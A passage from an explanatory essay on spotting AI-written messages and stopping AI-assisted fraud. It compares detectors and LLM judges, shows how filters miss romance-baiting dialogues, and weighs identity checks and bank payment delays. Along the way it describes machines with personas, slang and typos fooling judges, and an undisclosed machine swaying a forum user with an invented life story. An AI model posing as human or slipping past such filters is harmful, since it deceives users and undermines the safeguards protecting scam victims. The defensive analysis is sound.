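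GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of LLM text, was right 89% of the time when given only the witnesses' messages. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, found that two detection tools reached 88% accuracy on written texts, well above human accuracy. General-purpose LLMs also did quite well on the San Diego conversations, but only when the machine had no persona prompt.

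| Judge | Right overall | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Human players | 55% | 69% | 40% |

Giving a model a persona made little difference to GPTZero's accuracy, presumably because a persona changes the model's character more than the statistical patterns in its text. But GPTZero was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which isn't an LLM, while Opus and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time. Combining the two kinds of detector might work better than using either alone, though Hager and colleagues haven't yet tested this. They caution that the judges in these games asked probing questions, so ordinary conversations may contain less evidence.

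Outside a test, software usually has to judge one conversation at a time. GPTZero judged 77% of single conversations correctly, down from 89% with pairs. Most of the drop comes from single conversations being harder to judge, since a detector with that accuracy on pairs should get about 81% of single conversations right.

That is still too inaccurate for banning people. Suppose the detector correctly classifies 77% of machines and 77% of humans on a forum where one account in twenty is a machine. Among 1,000 accounts, it would flag 39 of the 50 machines and about 219 of the 950 humans, so only 15% of its flags would be correct. If it flagged an account in four separate conversations, the chance that the account was a machine would rise to about 87%, assuming the errors were independent. But they may not be, because a person whose natural style resembles an LLM's could be flagged every time.

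Some real people also use LLMs to write their messages. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the detector Pangram on what their 1,500 participants had written, and it flagged 92 participants. Even when a flag is correct, it shows only that a machine wrote some of the text, and a person may still be running the account.

An LLM can also do badly as a judge because it seldom labels anyone a machine. Rathi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same transcripts as their human readers. It caught only 25% of the machines and was right 49% of the time overall, which they took as a sign that it understood the difference between humans and machines less well than people. But it also recognised 92% of the humans, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.73, close to the readers' 0.69. GPT-4o seems to have told humans and machines apart about as well as the readers did, but it was much less likely to answer "machine".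 An operator could correct that bias by lowering the threshold for that answer. This would help less against a well-disguised machine, such as the one that used informal language and spelling mistakes, which GPT-4o judged to be human 95% of the time.

The seven chatbots in *When machines judge humanness* had a more serious problem. Each could ask a hidden partner up to ten questions before deciding whether it was human. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports that they identified the AI partner in only three of 98 tests. The study ran 238 tests in total, including those with human partners. On average, the chatbots gave machines an 88% chance of being human and people a 78% chance, so a lower threshold for labeling a partner as AI would have led them to label more humans than machines.

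The chatbot judges made some of the same mistakes as human judges. They asked most often about feelings and memories, which LLMs can easily invent. *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026) reports that they caught 6.1% of the machines with minimal instructions and none of those with detailed ones. The judges included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models may do better, as Opus 4.6 did with the San Diego transcripts.

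Automated detection could help the tenant if her messaging app ran it, and it could give the bicycle seller better evidence than slang. The gardener could rightly reply that detectors often make mistakes.

### Why content filters miss friendly conversation

A filter could also look for harmful messages, whoever wrote them. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that developers use for this purpose. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues of each kind and counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it. The romance-baiting dialogues covered a week of building trust, before any theft.

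| Filter | Tax scams | Online shopping scams | Romance baiting | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 97.6% | 75.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0% | 0% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Google's Perspective API | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |

The researchers found that every flag on a romance-baiting dialogue was a mistake. OpenAI's filter, for example, classified a message with the words "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. The filter flagged far more of these dialogues than ordinary chats, but perhaps only because they were long. Each had at least 210 turns, and one misclassified message was enough to flag the whole dialogue.

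The OpenAI and Google filters screen mainly for abusive language, and Llama Guard recognises more explicit scams. In a romance-baiting scam, nearly every message would be harmless if it came from a real friend. Gressel and colleagues therefore propose software that monitors whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments.

Such software might catch frauds that nobody suspects, but it would need access to weeks of private messages. Platforms can't read messages on the encrypted apps that scammers prefer. A company that supplies the LLM may see only the friendly messages if a human specialist takes over to ask for the money. A tool on the victim's own phone could check the whole conversation without sending it anywhere, but she would have to install it before she came to trust the scammer more than the tool's warnings.

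### Checking who is there

People can often check who is contacting them without judging the conversation itself. A customer can ring the number on her bank card, and a father who gets a ransom call in his daughter's voice can ring her phone.

Calling back requires a number from an independent source. The gardener has only the contact details her friend gave her, so a call would show at most that someone answers. Meeting in person would rule out a text-only machine but not a fraudster. The women who flew to Ghana came home still believing in their soldier. Anyone who proposes such a meeting should choose a public place and tell someone where they are going.

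Gressel and colleagues suggest asking the other party to do a task that people still do better than LLMs, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. Any such puzzle will probably stop working as models improve. It also fails when a human scammer uses an LLM to write messages, because the human can solve the puzzle.

Proof-of-personhood schemes would let people show they are human without repeated tests. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans a person's irises and issues them a digital ID meant to be unique. A website can then use cryptography to check that an account belongs to a human who has not already registered, without learning the person's name.

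The scan itself still carries a privacy risk, since people can't replace their irises as they would a stolen password. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting such data there. Any such scheme also risks excluding people who can't or won't enrol, and a website that requires an ID may frighten away people who need anonymity.

These schemes are better at limiting the number of fake accounts than at showing who writes a message. If each person could have only one account on a review site, one operator could not easily pose as ten satisfied diners. But a person with a valid ID can still let an LLM write everything. Scam compounds already buy identities for their accounts at $70 to $100 each, according to Gressel and colleagues, and they hold thousands of workers who would pass an iris scan.

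### Protecting the payment

A bank can stop a fraudulent payment without knowing whether the customer's new friend is a machine, as long as it has some sign that the payment is unusual, such as a large first transfer to a stranger's account. Since October 2024, British banks that have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud may hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. They must also refund most victims tricked into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000, which gives them a financial reason to hold suspicious payments.

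A delay inconveniences honest customers only when they make an unusual payment, whereas general suspicion affects every conversation. Suppose one in 50 delayed payments is fraudulent, the average fraudulent payment is £5,000, and 30% of victims change their minds during the delay. The bank then prevents an average of £1,500 in fraud for every 49 honest payments it delays, so the delay is worthwhile if it costs each honest customer less than about £30. This calculation doesn't depend on how many victims suspect they are talking to a machine.

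A warning without a delay may achieve little. According to Charlotte Cowles's account, the bank teller who handed her the cash also gave her a sheet of paper warning about scams. She thanked the teller and left. A day's wait would have given her time to reconsider and someone to talk to, which the callers had denied her.

Some evidence suggests that a conversation with bank staff works better. AARP, an American organisation for older people, trains bank employees to recognise signs of financial exploitation and step in. In a Virginia Tech evaluation, trained employees saved about 16 times as much money as untrained ones. A few large cases can dominate such a total, so the typical benefit may be much smaller. But the employees were protecting people who had often failed to recognise the fraud themselves.

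Delay is probably less effective against a romance scam, whose victims already have weeks to reconsider. A fraudster can also coach a victim to tell the bank that the money is for a new kitchen, or keep each request small enough to escape attention. A second opinion may help more than delay alone if the victim is willing to say what is going on, but Wongbandue was not.

The gardener could arrange a second opinion while she still has nothing at stake. She could agree with her sister that neither of them will send money to anyone they have met only online without telling the other first. She wouldn't have to accuse her friend of anything, or even decide whether her friend is human. She could also ask her bank for a low transfer limit that takes a day to raise.

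These measures only work when there is a payment to stop. If a forum user changes his mind about a policy after reading a life story invented by an undisclosed machine, no bank is involved, and he may pass the story on before anyone exposes the account.
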